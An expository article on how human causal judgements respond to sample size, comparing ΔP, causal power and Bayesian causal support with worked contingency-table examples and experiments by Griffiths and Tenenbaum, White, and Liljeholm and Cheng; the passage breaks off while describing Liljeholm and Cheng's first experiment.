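# Sample size in human causal judgement: how inferences from data depart from Bayesian benchmarks

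## What are people judging when they ask whether a treatment works?

Causal judgement is deciding, from observation, whether one thing causes another and how strongly. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory since the 1960s, often with medical puzzles in which participants read how many patients took a drug, how many did not, and how many in each group fell ill. The number of patients is the sample size. The same pattern is usually better evidence in a larger sample, and Bayesian probability theory, the mathematics of revising beliefs from data, can be used to calculate how much better. People's judgements usually change less with sample size than this calculation says they should.

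Take an invented trial of a drug meant to prevent an illness, with ten people in each group.

| | Fell ill | Stayed well |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 3 | 7 |
| Went without | 6 | 4 |

If a second trial had a thousand people in each group, and 300 of the treated and 600 of the untreated fell ill, the percentages would be the same as in the first trial. How should a reader's conclusion change?

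Chance could easily explain the gap in the small trial. If the drug did nothing and the nine illnesses were distributed at random among the twenty people, three or fewer would occur in the treated group about 18 per cent of the time. With two thousand people, chance would almost never produce a gap this wide. So the reader should be much surer after the large trial that the drug does something. But the drug appears to halve the risk in both trials, so the larger sample is no reason to raise the estimate of its effect.

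### Two measures of strength

Four counts arranged like this make a contingency table. Most experiments on causal learning have used one, either printed whole or dealt out case by case, as Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005) explain in *Structure and strength in causal induction*. The simplest summary of the table is ΔP ("delta P"), the probability of the effect with the cause minus its probability without it:

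ΔP = P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause)

The vertical bar means "given". For the drug trial, ΔP is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, and the minus sign indicates a cause that prevents the effect.

Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, objected that ΔP measures how two things vary together, not how well one produces the other. Cheng's example is an allergy test. The doctor scratched a grid on Cheng's back and put a different food on each scratch, and hives broke out at every spot. But Cheng was also allergic to the scratches, and hives came up on scratched skin with no food on it. ΔP was therefore zero for every food, yet the test had not ruled out an allergy to any of them, because the scratches alone would have caused hives at every spot.

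Causal power corrects for this. It is the estimated probability that a cause produces the effect in cases where it has the opportunity to do so. To derive it, let the background causes produce the effect with probability w₀, and let the candidate cause produce it, independently, with probability w₁. Without the candidate, the effect occurs with probability w₀. With the candidate, it occurs if either succeeds, which has probability w₀ + w₁ − w₀w₁ (the last term keeps the cases where both succeed from counting twice). Subtracting gives ΔP = w₁(1 − w₀), and dividing by 1 − w₀ recovers w₁:

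causal power of a producing cause = ΔP / (1 − P(effect | no cause))

A preventive cause can act only where the effect would otherwise have occurred. It lets the effect through with probability 1 − w₁, so ΔP is −w₀w₁, and

causal power of a preventing cause = −ΔP / P(effect | no cause)

These two rules for combining causes are called noisy-OR and noisy-AND-NOT. In the drug trial, the power is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so the drug stops half of the illnesses it could have stopped. For the allergy test, the power is correctly undefined, because the formula gives zero divided by zero.

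Griffiths and Tenenbaum illustrate the difference with an example in which researchers inject mice with a chemical and check whether a gene becomes active. In one experiment, 30 of 60 uninjected mice express the gene, compared with 36 of 60 injected mice. In another, with a different chemical and gene, the counts are 54 of 60 and 60 of 60. ΔP is 0.1 in both. But if the injected mice would have resembled the uninjected ones without the injection, the gene would have been inactive in about 30 of them in the first experiment. The chemical activated it in six of those, a power of 0.2. In the second experiment, the gene would have been inactive in only six, and the chemical activated it in all six, a power of 1.

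ΔP can also change while causal power stays at 1. Liljeholm and Cheng (2009), in *The Influence of Virtual Sample Size on Confidence and Causal-Strength Judgments*, imagine a mineral that may cause headaches as a side effect, and produce this pattern by varying how common headaches are without it.

| Example | Effect without cause | Effect with cause | ΔP | Causal power | Cases open to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
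| Mice, weaker chemical | 30/60 | 36/60 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 30 |
| Mice, stronger chemical | 54/60 | 60/60 | 0.1 | 1 | 6 |
| Mineral, headaches common | 48/64 | 64/64 | 0.25 | 1 | 16 |
| Mineral, headaches rare | 16/64 | 64/64 | 0.75 | 1 | 48 |

Liljeholm and Cheng call the number in the last column the virtual sample size. It can be far smaller than the number of patients or mice in the study, and the stronger chemical's perfect score is based on six animals.

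Although ΔP and causal power differ, Griffiths and Tenenbaum showed that both are maximum-likelihood estimates of w₁, meaning the value that makes the observed counts most probable. Causal power is the estimate under the noisy rules above, and ΔP is the estimate under the assumption that a cause adds a fixed amount to the probability of the effect.

### How strong, and whether at all

*Bayesian Generic Priors for Causal Learning* (Lu, Yuille and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes two questions people can ask about a cause. The first is how likely the cause is to produce or prevent the effect. Answering it requires a strength judgement, which statisticians would call parameter estimation. The second is how likely it is that a causal link exists at all, which requires a structure judgement, or model selection in statistical terms.

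Sample size matters differently for judging how strong a treatment's effect is and for judging whether it has one. ΔP and causal power contain only proportions, so multiplying every count in the table by a hundred changes neither. Someone who rates the drug's strength at 50 out of 100 after both the small trial and the large one has therefore made no mistake. It would be a mistake, though, to give the same answer after both trials when asked whether the drug works at all.

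A strength estimate alone can be a poor guide to whether a treatment works. Griffiths and Tenenbaum quote James Currie, an eighteenth-century physician who treated fever by dousing patients with cold water. In one outbreak, sixteen people fell ill and two died. Currie doused seven, and all seven recovered. Both deaths were therefore among the other nine, so the estimated preventive power of cold water against death is exactly 1. But even if the water had no effect, there was about a 30 per cent chance that both deaths would fall among those nine. Encouraged by the result, Currie went on to douse hundreds. Griffiths and Tenenbaum also cite a ΔP of only about 0.00083 for smoking and lung cancer, even though that link is well established.

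The two judgements can rank treatments in opposite orders. In *Structure learning in human causal induction*, Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2000) describe a chemical after which 7 of 100 injected rats express a gene, against none of 100 uninjected rats. For a second chemical, the counts are 53 and 46. ΔP is 0.07 for both, and causal power is higher for the second (0.13 against 0.07). But the evidence for a link is much better for the first. Seven cases would all fall in the injected group by chance less than one time in a hundred, whereas a lead at least as large as 53 to 46 would arise by chance about one time in five.

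Ordinary language blurs these distinctions. Liljeholm and Cheng point to an earlier experiment that asked people "how strongly they thought" some rays caused a virus to mutate. "Strongly" can describe either the causing or the thinking, and a participant who read it the second way would be reporting confidence. Confidence in an estimate of strength also differs from belief in a link, since someone may be certain that a drug works but quite unsure whether it prevents a third of illnesses or two thirds. Such confidence should also grow with the sample. So a strength rating that rises with sample size may only show that the participant answered a different question from the one the experimenter meant.

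### Causal graphs and third factors

A structure judgement needs a list of possible structures, and researchers usually draw them as causal graphs. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, give the full name, directed acyclic graph: "directed" because arrows have a direction, "acyclic" because following them never leads back to the start. A missing arrow is as much an assumption as a drawn one. For the drug trial, two graphs are enough:

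- **Link:** background causes → illness ← drug
- **No link:** background causes → illness, with the drug standing apart

ΔP and causal power are both estimates of the weight on the drug's arrow, and both take for granted that the arrow is there.

They also assume that the background causes are equally common in both groups. When they aren't, the likely reason is confounding, which Hernán and Robins (2024), in their textbook *Causal Inference*, define as the bias due to common causes of treatment and outcome. For instance, doctors may give aspirin more often to people with heart disease, which itself raises the risk of stroke. The graph then has arrows from heart disease to both aspirin and stroke, and comparing people who do and do not take aspirin mixes the effect of the drug with that of the disease.

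In Cheng's example, breast-feeding mothers might be more absent-minded than other mothers only because they get up at night and sleep less. Suppose that breast-feeding has no effect on the mind, that lack of sleep makes a mother absent-minded half the time, that nothing else does, and that 80 per cent of breast-feeding mothers are short of sleep against 40 per cent of the rest. Then 40 per cent of the breast-feeding group are absent-minded and 20 per cent of the others. ΔP is 0.2 and the apparent causal power is 0.25, but the true causal power is zero. A survey of a million mothers would have much less random error but produce the same wrong number, because more data does not remove confounding. Random assignment does remove it, on average, because a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, so neither heart disease nor anything else about the patient can affect that decision.

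Effect modification is a difference in how well a treatment works between groups, and it can occur even in a perfectly randomised trial. Hernán and Robins give an invented example in which a heart transplant raises the risk of death from 0.4 to 0.6 in women and lowers it from 0.6 to 0.4 in men. With equal numbers of women and men, the average effect is zero, although the transplant changes the risk for both. Whether an effect differs between groups can also depend on how it is measured. In another of their examples, a treatment raises risk from 0.8 to 0.9 in one group and from 0.1 to 0.2 in another. The risk difference is 0.1 in both groups, but the risk ratio is larger in the low-risk group (2 against 1.1). Causal power, calculated from these risks, is larger in the high-risk group (0.5 against 0.11).

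In a graph of a randomised trial, a variable that modifies the effect has an arrow into the outcome and none into the treatment. A gene that raised everyone's risk without changing the drug's effect would have the same arrows, so the graph alone does not distinguish the two cases. The terminology can also mislead. In *Causal Support*, Kale, Wu and Hullman (2021) call a gene a "confounding factor" when it changes both the rate of a disease and how well a treatment works. By Hernán and Robins's definitions, this is effect modification, because the gene need not influence who receives the treatment.

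### Weighing one graph against another

The odds of one hypothesis against another are the ratio of their probabilities, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Even odds give zero. Odds of nine to one give 2.20, and one to nine gives −2.20. On this scale Bayes' rule, which states how a belief should change with evidence, becomes an addition:

log [P(link | data) / P(no link | data)] = log [P(data | link) / P(data | no link)] + log [P(link) / P(no link)]

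The last term is the prior log odds, which represents what the reader believed before seeing the data. The term before it depends on how probable the data are under each graph, and it adds the same amount to a sceptic's log odds as to an enthusiast's.

In an example with fixed illness rates for each graph, everyone has a 45 per cent risk without the arrow. With the arrow, the risk is 60 per cent for the untreated and 30 per cent for the treated. The results of the small trial are then about 2.5 times as probable with the arrow as without, and the logarithm of 2.5 is 0.92. A reader who started at even odds should now give the link a probability of about 72 per cent, and one who started at 10 per cent should rise to about 22 per cent. In the trial a hundred times as large, the logarithm is also a hundred times as large, about 92, which would outweigh any ordinary prior.

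Kale and colleagues gave participants this kind of choice, asking them to divide 100 votes between a graph with an arrow from treatment to disease and one without. Hullman (2021) explains in *What should we expect in comparing human causal inference to Bayesian models?* that participants were to treat these as the only plausible explanations and as equally likely in advance. That sets the prior log odds to zero, so the votes should reflect only the data. On the simplified figures above, the graph with the arrow should get 72 votes. But those figures favour the arrow because the rates were picked to match the results, and nobody running a real trial knows the rates beforehand. Causal support, the measure that Griffiths and Tenenbaum proposed, instead averages over all the rates that each graph allows.

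## How much should belief change as the sample grows?

Causal support is the logarithm of a ratio. The numerator is the average probability of the observed counts over all the strengths that the link graph allows, and the denominator is the same average for the no-link graph.

The smallest possible experiment has one mouse injected with a chemical and one left alone. As before, w₀ is the probability that background causes switch a gene on, and w₁ the probability that the chemical does. Tenenbaum and Griffiths gave both strengths a uniform prior, which makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. Without the arrow, each mouse fails to express the gene with probability 1 − w₀, so the probability that neither expresses it is (1 − w₀)². The average of this over all values of w₀ is 1/3. With the arrow, the chemical must fail as well, which multiplies the probability by 1 − w₁.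 That factor averages 1/2, so the result is 1/6. The other outcomes need the same arithmetic:

| Which mouse expresses the gene | Probability without link | Probability with link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.5 |
| Only the uninjected mouse | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0.5 |
| Only the injected mouse | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Both | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1.25 |

Each column of probabilities adds up to 1. The arrow makes it more probable that the injected mouse expresses the gene, so it must make other results less probable. If only the injected mouse expresses the gene, the ratio is 2 and causal support is log 2, or 0.69. A reader who started at even odds should then give the link a probability of 67 per cent.

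Larger tables work the same way, with one factor for each case. Suppose that b of n treated cases and a of m untreated cases show the effect. Then

P(data | no link) = ∫ w₀^(a+b) (1 − w₀)^(n+m−a−b) dw₀

P(data | link) = ∫∫ w₀^a (1 − w₀)^(m−a) p^b (1 − p)^(n−b) dw₀ dw₁

where the integrals run from 0 to 1 and p is the probability of the effect in a treated case, which is w₀ + w₁ − w₀w₁ for a producing cause (noisy-OR) and w₀(1 − w₁) for a preventing one (noisy-AND-NOT). Statisticians call the ratio of these two averages a Bayes factor.

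The no-link integral has an exact solution, the beta function, which for whole numbers is B(r, s) = (r − 1)!(s − 1)!/(r + s − 1)!. The link integral usually has no simple formula. Griffiths and Tenenbaum therefore drew 100,000 random pairs of strengths, calculated the probability of the data for each pair, and took the average. Kale and colleagues also simulated their benchmark, using 10,000 draws, and added a third strength for the gene that causes the disease.

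In the small drug trial, 3 of 10 treated and 6 of 10 untreated people fell ill. For these results, the noisy-AND-NOT rule gives a ratio of 1.82 and causal support of 0.60. Starting from even odds, this raises the probability that the drug does something to 65 per cent, less than the 72 per cent obtained earlier from rates picked to match the results. For the trial a hundred times as large, causal support is about 90, so it is beyond reasonable doubt that the drug does something.

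James Currie's data on cold water give causal support of 0.96, slightly more than the small drug trial. Although the water's preventive power in these data is perfect, a reader with no prior opinion should have been only 72 per cent sure that it had any effect.

### Why averaging penalises the more flexible graph

The link graph includes the no-link graph as the special case where the link has zero strength, so its best fit to the data is always at least as good. A comparison based only on best fit would therefore never favour the no-link graph, even when the treatment had no effect.

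Averaging prevents this because it also includes the strengths at which the link graph fits badly. *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020) gives the exact penalty as an "Occam factor" between 0 and 1, which multiplies the best-fitting probability to give the averaged probability. The factor is named after Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two adequate explanations. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) approximates it as the width of the range of strengths that remain plausible after the data, divided by the width of the range before. If only a tenth of the possible strengths fit well, the averaged probability is about a tenth of the best-fitting probability.

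Averaging over w₀ penalises both graphs, but the link graph is also penalised for averaging over w₁. Griffiths and Tenenbaum explain that adding a strength parameter usually enlarges the space of possibilities much more than it enlarges the region where the fit improves.

In the small drug trial, the best-fitting link makes the results 2.52 times as probable as the best-fitting no-link graph does. Averaging over the possible strengths of the link reduces this ratio by about a quarter, to 1.82. In the large trial, averaging reduces the ratio by a factor of about 12, because two thousand cases leave a much narrower range of plausible strengths. But the best-fit ratio in that trial has 41 digits, so the larger penalty hardly matters. When the treatment does nothing, there is no such gain in fit, and the penalty determines which graph the data support.

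### An exact formula

One family of tables can be solved by hand. Suppose there are n treated and n untreated cases, and b of the treated cases and none of the untreated cases show the effect. Suppose also that the cause, if there is one, produces the effect rather than preventing it.

Without the link, all 2n cases share the same probability w₀, and b of them show the effect. The likelihood averaged over w₀ is B(2n − b + 1, b + 1).

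With the link, it is easier to work with failures than with strengths. Let q = 1 − w₀ be the probability that the background fails to produce the effect, and let r = q(1 − w₁) be the probability that the background and the cause both fail. The n untreated cases contribute qⁿ, and the treated cases contribute (1 − r)^b r^(n−b). Since w₁ is uniform, r is uniform between 0 and q for any given q, with density 1/q. So

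P(data | link) = ∫∫ q^(n−1) (1 − r)^b r^(n−b) dr dq, for r between 0 and q

For a fixed r, q runs from r to 1, and the integral of q^(n−1) over that range is (1 − rⁿ)/n. That leaves a single integral over r:

P(data | link) = (1/n) ∫ (1 − r)^b [r^(n−b) − r^(2n−b)] dr = (1/n) [B(n − b + 1, b + 1) − B(2n − b + 1, b + 1)]

Dividing by the no-link probability gives

likelihood ratio = (1/n) [B(n − b + 1, b + 1) / B(2n − b + 1, b + 1) − 1]

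If two of four treated cases show the effect, the beta functions are B(3, 3) = 1/30 and B(7, 3) = 1/252. Their ratio is 8.4. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 gives 1.85, whose natural logarithm is 0.62.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum use this table and five others to illustrate the effect of sample size. The formula gives these values for them:

| Treated | Untreated | Likelihood ratio | Causal support | Probability of a link, from even odds |
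|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/4 | 0/4 | 1.85 | 0.62 | 65% |
| 10/20 | 0/20 | 448 | 6.10 | 99.8% |
| 25/50 | 0/50 | 76 million | 18.15 | Near certainty |
| 0/4 | 0/4 | 1/5 | −1.61 | 17% |
| 0/20 | 0/20 | 1/21 | −3.04 | 4.5% |
| 0/50 | 0/50 | 1/51 | −3.93 | 1.9% |

ΔP and causal power are both 0.5 throughout the top three rows and zero throughout the bottom three.

The same numbers apply to a treatment that prevents illness, with "ill" and "well" swapped, because preventing an illness is the same as producing its absence. If all 20 untreated people and 10 of 20 treated people fell ill, causal support would again be 6.10.

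A published value provides a check on the formula. Griffiths and Tenenbaum describe a doctor testing a new treatment for an invented disease, Hopkins–Francis syndrome. All twenty treated patients lose their symptoms within a month, and all twenty patients on a placebo keep theirs. Griffiths and Tenenbaum's simulation gave causal support of 23.32, and the formula gives the same value when n and b are both 20.

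In the earlier stages of the story, before there is a placebo group, causal support is 0.41 after one recovery, 0.73 after three and 1.29 after twenty. ΔP and causal power are undefined at these stages because every patient was treated. For n recoveries out of n and no comparison group, the likelihood ratio is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n + 1), which grows very slowly. Twenty recoveries give odds of 3.6 to 1, and a million would give only about 14 to 1, because a disease that nearly always clears up by itself would explain them almost as well. The twenty placebo patients rule that explanation out. A docter who already knew that the disease never clears up unaided would not need the placebo group, but the uniform prior on w₀ does not include that knowledge. How much belief should change with sample size therefore depends on which cases the larger sample adds.

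### Evidence against a link accumulates slowly

Increasing the sample from 4 to 50 cases per group raises causal support from 0.62 to 18.15 when half the treated cases show the effect. When no case in either group shows it, the same increase lowers support only from −1.61 to −3.93.

When the effect is real, each new pair of cases, one treated and one untreated, multiplies the link graph's advantage in best fit by the same factor. If half the treated cases and none of the untreated ones show the effect, that factor is about 1.54, which adds 0.43 to the logarithm of the advantage. The Occam penalty subtracts only about log n, where n is the number of pairs. After the first few cases, causal support is close to 0.43n − log n + 0.5, and the 0.43n term soon dominates.

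When no case shows the effect, both graphs can fit the data perfectly by setting their strengths to zero, so only the penalty separates them. Each treated case multiplies the link graph's probability by 1 − w₁, the chance that the cause fails. The average of (1 − w₁)ⁿ over a uniform w₁ is exactly 1/(n + 1), so causal support is −log(n + 1). Fifty failures make it very unlikely that the cause works half the time, but they are unsurprising if it works once in a thousand times. More data of this kind rules out weaker and weaker links, but never all of them.

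If half the treated cases and none of the untreated cases show the effect, 16 cases per group are enough to raise a reader's belief in a link from 50 to 99 per cent, and 24 are more than enough for 99.9 per cent. But if no case in either group shows the effect, it takes 98 cases per group to reach 99 per cent belief that there is no link, and 998 to reach 99.9 per cent.

Evidence against a link accumulates even more slowly when the effect is common without the cause. With 100 cases per group, causal support is about −1.8 if half the cases in each group show the effect, and −4.6 if none do. When the same proportion of each group shows the effect, and that proportion is strictly between 0 and 1, support eventually falls with half the natural logarithm of the sample size, so a hundredfold increase in the sample lowers it by only about 2.3.

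Most Bayesian tests of whether an effect exists show the same asymmetry. Johnson and Rossell (2010), in *On the use of non‐local prior densities in Bayesian hypothesis tests*, traced it to priors that give appreciable probability to effects close to zero. Datta, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *On Bayes factor functions*, give the rates under such a prior. When an effect exists, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect shrinks exponentially with the sample size n, but when there is no effect, the Bayes factor in favour of one shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Evidence for a true absence of effect grows faster under priors that vanish fast enough at zero. With inverse-moment priors, which are of this kind, it grows exponentially in √n.

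So the slow growth comes from the prior on strength and is not a general law of rational belief. Suppose someone knew that a chemical, if it worked at all, worked at least 20 per cent of the time, and considered all strengths from 0.2 to 1 equally likely. For the tables with no effect in either group, the likelihood ratio would be 0.8ⁿ/(n + 1) instead of 1/(n + 1). At 50 cases per group, causal support would be −15.1 instead of −3.93. With a prior like this, which sets a minimum strength for an effect, "no effect" can be a well-supported conclusion. Other priors on strength would also affect how people's answers should be judged.

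In *A Puzzle of Proportions*, Dablander, Huth and colleagues (2021) show how much the choice of prior can matter in medical statistics. They compared two standard Bayesian tests of whether two groups have the same risk. One gives each group's risk its own uniform prior. The other puts priors on the log odds of the risks, so that an ordinary effect multiplies the odds by a moderate amount. If there are 0 events among 100 people in each group, the uniform priors make the data 50.75 times as probable if the risks are equal as if they differ. The log-odds priors give a factor of 1.40, which is practically no evidence.

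The disagreement makes sense. Doubling the odds of a very rare event leaves it very rare, so someone who expects effects of that sort should learn little from seeing no events in either group, while someone who thinks the treated group's risk could be anything from 0 to 1 should learn a lot.

Causal support favours the absence of a link even more strongly here, by a factor of 101. Under the noisy-OR rule, a cause can only raise the risk. The test with two uniform priors also allows the cause to lower it, so about twice as many pairs of tiny risks fit the data under that test. In 39 null results from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Dablander and colleagues found that the median factor in favour of no difference was 12.30 with uniform priors and 4.79 with log-odds priors. The gap was widest where events were rare. Comparisons of two HPV vaccines gave factors of around 100 with uniform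 priors and never more than 10 with log-odds priors. At 50 events per 100 people in each group, the factors were much closer (5.70 and 3.67).

Experiments that score people's judgements against causal support use a benchmark that depends on the assumed prior on causal strength. The prior has fairly little effect when there is strong evidence for a link, because the term proportional to the sample size soon outweighs it. When the evidence favours no link, the prior mostly determines the benchmark's value.

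Because of the tension between fit and penalty, data that show a weak positive effect can lower the probability of a link. The two chemicals with a ΔP of 0.07 illustrate this. When 7 in 100 injected rats express the gene and no uninjected rats do, causal support is 1.04, and the probability of a link rises from 50 to 74 per cent. When the counts are 53 and 46, causal support is about −0.8, and the probability falls from 50 to about 30 per cent, even though more of the injected rats expressed the gene. Chance often produces a lead of 53 to 46, and most of the strengths that the link graph allows would have produced a bigger one.

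But if the counts were 530 and 460 out of 1,000, causal support would be about 2.6 and the probability of a link about 93 per cent. So even when the percentages stay the same, a larger sample can mean that a neutral reader should switch from doubting the link to being fairly confident of it.

### The chi-square test

Pearson's chi-square, a test for contingency tables that long predates causal support, compares each count in the table with the count expected if cause and effect were unrelated. It squares each difference, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results. If every count doubles, so does chi-square, which makes it an obvious alternative to causal support as an account of how sample size should matter.

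Griffiths and Tenenbaum show that half of chi-square is a rough substitute for causal support when the sample is large and the effect is small. In a very large sample, nearly all of each integral comes from strengths close to the best-fitting ones, so they replace each integral with the maximum likelihood. Causal support then becomes the log ratio of these maxima, which is half of a standard statistic called G². If the cause is also weak, G² is close to chi-square.

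In the large drug trial, half of chi-square is 90.9 and causal support is 89.9. In the small trial, the values are 0.91 and 0.60, so half of chi-square overstates the evidence by about 50%. It can also understate the evidence when the effect is strong. For 25/50 against 0/50, half of chi-square is 16.7 and causal support is 18.15.

Replacing averages with maxima also throws away the Occam penalty. The simplest correction comes from an approximation that the statistician Harold Jeffreys devised in the 1930s. Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers (2026), in *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values*, write the Bayes factor in favour of no effect as

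constant × √n × exp(−W/2)

where W is the squared ratio of the estimated effect to its standard error, and plays the part of chi-square. Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives the evidence for an effect as W/2 − ½ log n, minus a constant that depends on the prior. The plain chi-square approximation keeps only W/2.

The missing term matters most to people who judge evidence by p-values, since a p-value for a table like these depends on chi-square alone. For p-values below 0.10 and a standard prior, Aust and colleagues simplify the formula further, to 3p√n. By this formula, data with p = 0.05 are 1.5 times as probable without an effect as with one when the sample is 100, and 15 times as probable when it is 10,000. A fixed pattern is still better evidence in a larger sample. But for the p-value to stay at 0.05 as the sample grows, the observed effect has to shrink, and a tiny effect in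 a huge sample is close to what one would expect from no effect. Aust and colleagues compared Jeffreys's approximation with full Bayes factors for 704 published t-tests and 39 comparisons of proportions. In the t-tests, the approximation was off by more than a factor of three only for very small samples.

Chi-square does worst when the two groups have equal proportions. Tenenbaum and Griffiths point out that it is then zero, whatever the proportions and the number of cases. Causal support distinguishes between such tables by how many chances the cause had to produce a visible effect. Suppose a chemical is thought to switch a gene on, and each group has eight mice. If no mouse expresses the gene, the chemical had eight chances to switch it on and failed every time, and causal support is −2.20. If four mice in each group express it, the chemical probably had only about four chances, and support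 is −0.70. If all sixteen express it, the chemical had no chance to produce a visible effect. Support is then 0.31, slightly above zero because a second cause would make it a little less surprising that every mouse expressed the gene.

Chi-square also doesn't depend on the direction of the effect. It is 13.3 whether 10 of 20 injected mice and no uninjected mice express the gene, or the other way round. If the chemical can only switch the gene on, the first result gives causal support of 6.10. The reverse gives −3.04, the same as if no mouse in either group had expressed the gene, because only the 20 injected mice that didn't express it count against the chemical. An experimenter who thought the chemical might also switch the gene off would need a third graph to treat the reversed result as evidence for that.

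### Rates and doses

The method requires only rules that give the probability of the data under each graph and a prior for every unknown quantity in those rules, so the data need not be a table of four counts. Kale and colleagues, for example, extended it to four competing explanations.

Some effects are counts of events over time, such as particles emitted by a radioactive compound. Griffiths and Tenenbaum model these counts with the Poisson distribution, which applies when events happen independently at a steady rate. Background events occur at one rate, and the cause, if there is a link, adds to that rate. Ten extra emissions in a minute are stronger evidence of a link when the background count is 10 than when it is 50, because a count that averages 50 varies more by chance. Observation time plays the role of sample size. For small differences, their approximation divides the squared difference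 between the two counts by the background count. Counting 60 emissions against a background of 50 gives a score of 2, while watching for ten times as long and counting 600 against 500 would give 20.

Causes can also vary in amount. Whether coffee keeps someone awake depends on how much they drink, not just whether they drink any. Pacer and Griffiths, in *A rational model of causal induction with continuous causes*, replace the single strength w₁ in the noisy-OR rule with an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 with the dose. The curve has two unknowns, the dose at which the cause works half the time and the steepness there. The calculation averages over both, along with the background strength, before comparing the two graphs. If the cause comes in only one dose, the curve reduces to a single number, and with a suitable prior the model becomes ordinary causal support.

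## Do people's causal judgements respond to sample size at all?

Experiments have produced conflicting results. The fourth experiment in White's (2003) *Making causal judgements from contingency information* varied the total number of cases, but according to Griffiths and Tenenbaum, this had no statistically significant effect on people's ratings of the cause. Griffiths and Tenenbaum then asked people to rank studies instead of rating them, and most adjusted for sample size in the right direction.

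White's null result fits White's own theory, in which people judge a cause by the proportion of cases that seem to confirm it:

proportion of confirming instances = (confirming cases − disconfirming cases) / all cases

In the small drug trial, the 7 treated people who stayed well and the 6 untreated people who fell ill seem to confirm that the drug prevents illness. The other 7 people count against it, so the measure is (13 − 7)/20 = 0.3. It is also 0.3 in the trial a hundred times as large, so someone who judged by this measure would give both trials the same rating.

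But the measure does depend on how the cases divide between the two groups. If the illness rates stay at 30 and 60 per cent, ΔP is −0.3 both for a trial with 100 treated and 10 untreated people and for one with 10 treated and 100 untreated. White's measure is 0.38 for the first trial and 0.22 for the second. White found that ratings followed differences of this kind when ΔP was constant, but did not vary significantly with ΔP when the proportion of confirming instances was constant.

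People do respond to the numbers of cases of each kind. Griffiths and Tenenbaum compared five models on twelve sets of ratings, most of them from experiments with groups of unequal size, and causal support gave the best or nearly the best fit to ten. It fit White's fourth experiment less well, where its correlation with the ratings was 0.68, compared with 0.86 for the proportion of confirming instances. Neither correlation is very precise, because people rated only eight patterns. The lack of a significant effect of the total number of cases could mean that people ignored the total or that they responded to it too weakly for the experiment to detect.

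### Rankings instead of ratings

Griffiths and Tenenbaum suspected that the rating scale had hidden an effect. Someone who finds a study of 50 mice slightly more convincing than a study of 20 may still give both 80 out of 100. Ranking the studies rules out such ties. It also removes differences in how people use a scale, since two people with the same belief may give ratings of 60 and 80.

In their second experiment, 20 members of the MIT community, rewarded with sweets, were given nine cards, each summarising an invented study of a chemical and a gene in mice. They ranked the studies from least to most likely, according to how likely the chemical seemed to cause gene expression. On three cards, half of the injected mice and none of the uninjected mice expressed the gene, with 4, 20 or 50 mice per group. On another three, with the same group sizes, no mouse expressed it. The remaining three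 cards were there to disguise the experiment's purpose.

Seventeen of the 20 placed the half-against-none studies in order of increasing size, and 16 placed the zero-effect studies in order of decreasing size. Causal support gives the same two orders. Three cards can be ordered in six ways, so if all 20 people had guessed, about three would have got each set right. The reversal in the zero-effect studies suggests that people weren't simply impressed by large numbers, because they would then have ranked the largest study highest in both sets.

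Griffiths and Tenenbaum took the wording of their question, which asks about likelihood, from White, so wording is unlikely to explain why the two experiments disagree. The experiments did differ in their participants and patterns of data.

The ranking task itself may have led participants to use sample size, however. When participants asked whether cards could tie, the experimenters told them to order those cards at random. Anyone reluctant to do that would look for a difference between the cards, and the only difference within each set was sample size. The experiment therefore shows that most people know in which direction sample size should change a conclusion, but they might not use that knowledge when they don't have to rank one study above another.

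People can also put the studies in the correct order without changing their beliefs by the right amount. According to causal support, a neutral reader's belief should rise from 65 per cent to near certainty across the half-against-none studies, but someone whose belief went from 60 to 61 to 62 per cent would put the cards in the same order.

The model fits do not settle whether people respond to sample size either. Causal support had an average rank correlation of 0.95 with participants' orders, but ΔP, which ignores sample size, reached 0.91, because the order of the nine cards depends mostly on the pattern rather than the sample size.

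Before comparing causal support with ratings in other experiments, Griffiths and Tenenbaum raised causal support to whatever power gave the best fit. In the experiments with the best-documented fits, that power was between 0.35 and 0.6. At a power of 0.45, a tenfold increase in causal support becomes less than a threefold increase in the predicted rating. The predictions could therefore correlate highly with people's ratings even if those ratings respond far too little to strong evidence.

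Their third experiment used the story of the doctor with a new treatment for Hopkins–Francis syndrome. Another 20 people ordered five cards, one for each stage: no patients, one recovery, three recoveries, twenty recoveries, and twenty recoveries with the placebo group added. Fifteen people produced exactly the order given by causal support, which a random order would match one time in 120. The other five partly agreed with it, with an average rank correlation of 0.51.

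People can therefore learn something from a growing sample even without a comparison group. But this was an easy test, since each card contained everything on the previous card plus something more. The placebo group adds about forty times as much causal support as the seventeen recoveries added before it. Each addition moves a study up one place in the ranking, so the result does not show whether anyone thought the placebo group added much more than the recoveries did.

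### Confidence and strength, rated separately

Liljeholm and Cheng asked about confidence and causal strength separately. In their first experiment, 52 students evaluated a company's tests of the minerals in an allergy medicine. One group judged whether each mineral produced headaches, and the other whether it relieved them. The patients appeared as 16 or 64 faces, frowning if the patient had a headache and smiling if not.

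For each mineral, participants first saw the patients before anyone had taken it. They rated how useful this group would be for testing the mineral, given its size and characteristics, and how confident they would feel about the results. Next they saw the same patients after taking the mineral. They could tick a box saying the mineral had absolutely no influence on headache, or estimate how many of 100 people without headaches would have one after taking it. The relief group instead estimated how many of 100 people with headaches would lose them. Finally, participants rated their confidence in the results again.

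Participants gave their first confidence rating before seeing any results, so the mineral's apparent strength could not affect it. But the "before" picture already showed the virtual sample size, which is the number of patients whom the mineral could still change. If 48 of 64 patients have a headache beforehand, the virtual sample size is 16 for a mineral that produces headaches and 48 for one that relieves them. Each participant judged twelve minerals, which covered every combination of the two sample sizes, two causal powers (0.25 and 1) and three virtual sample sizes (a quarter, three quarters or all of the patients).

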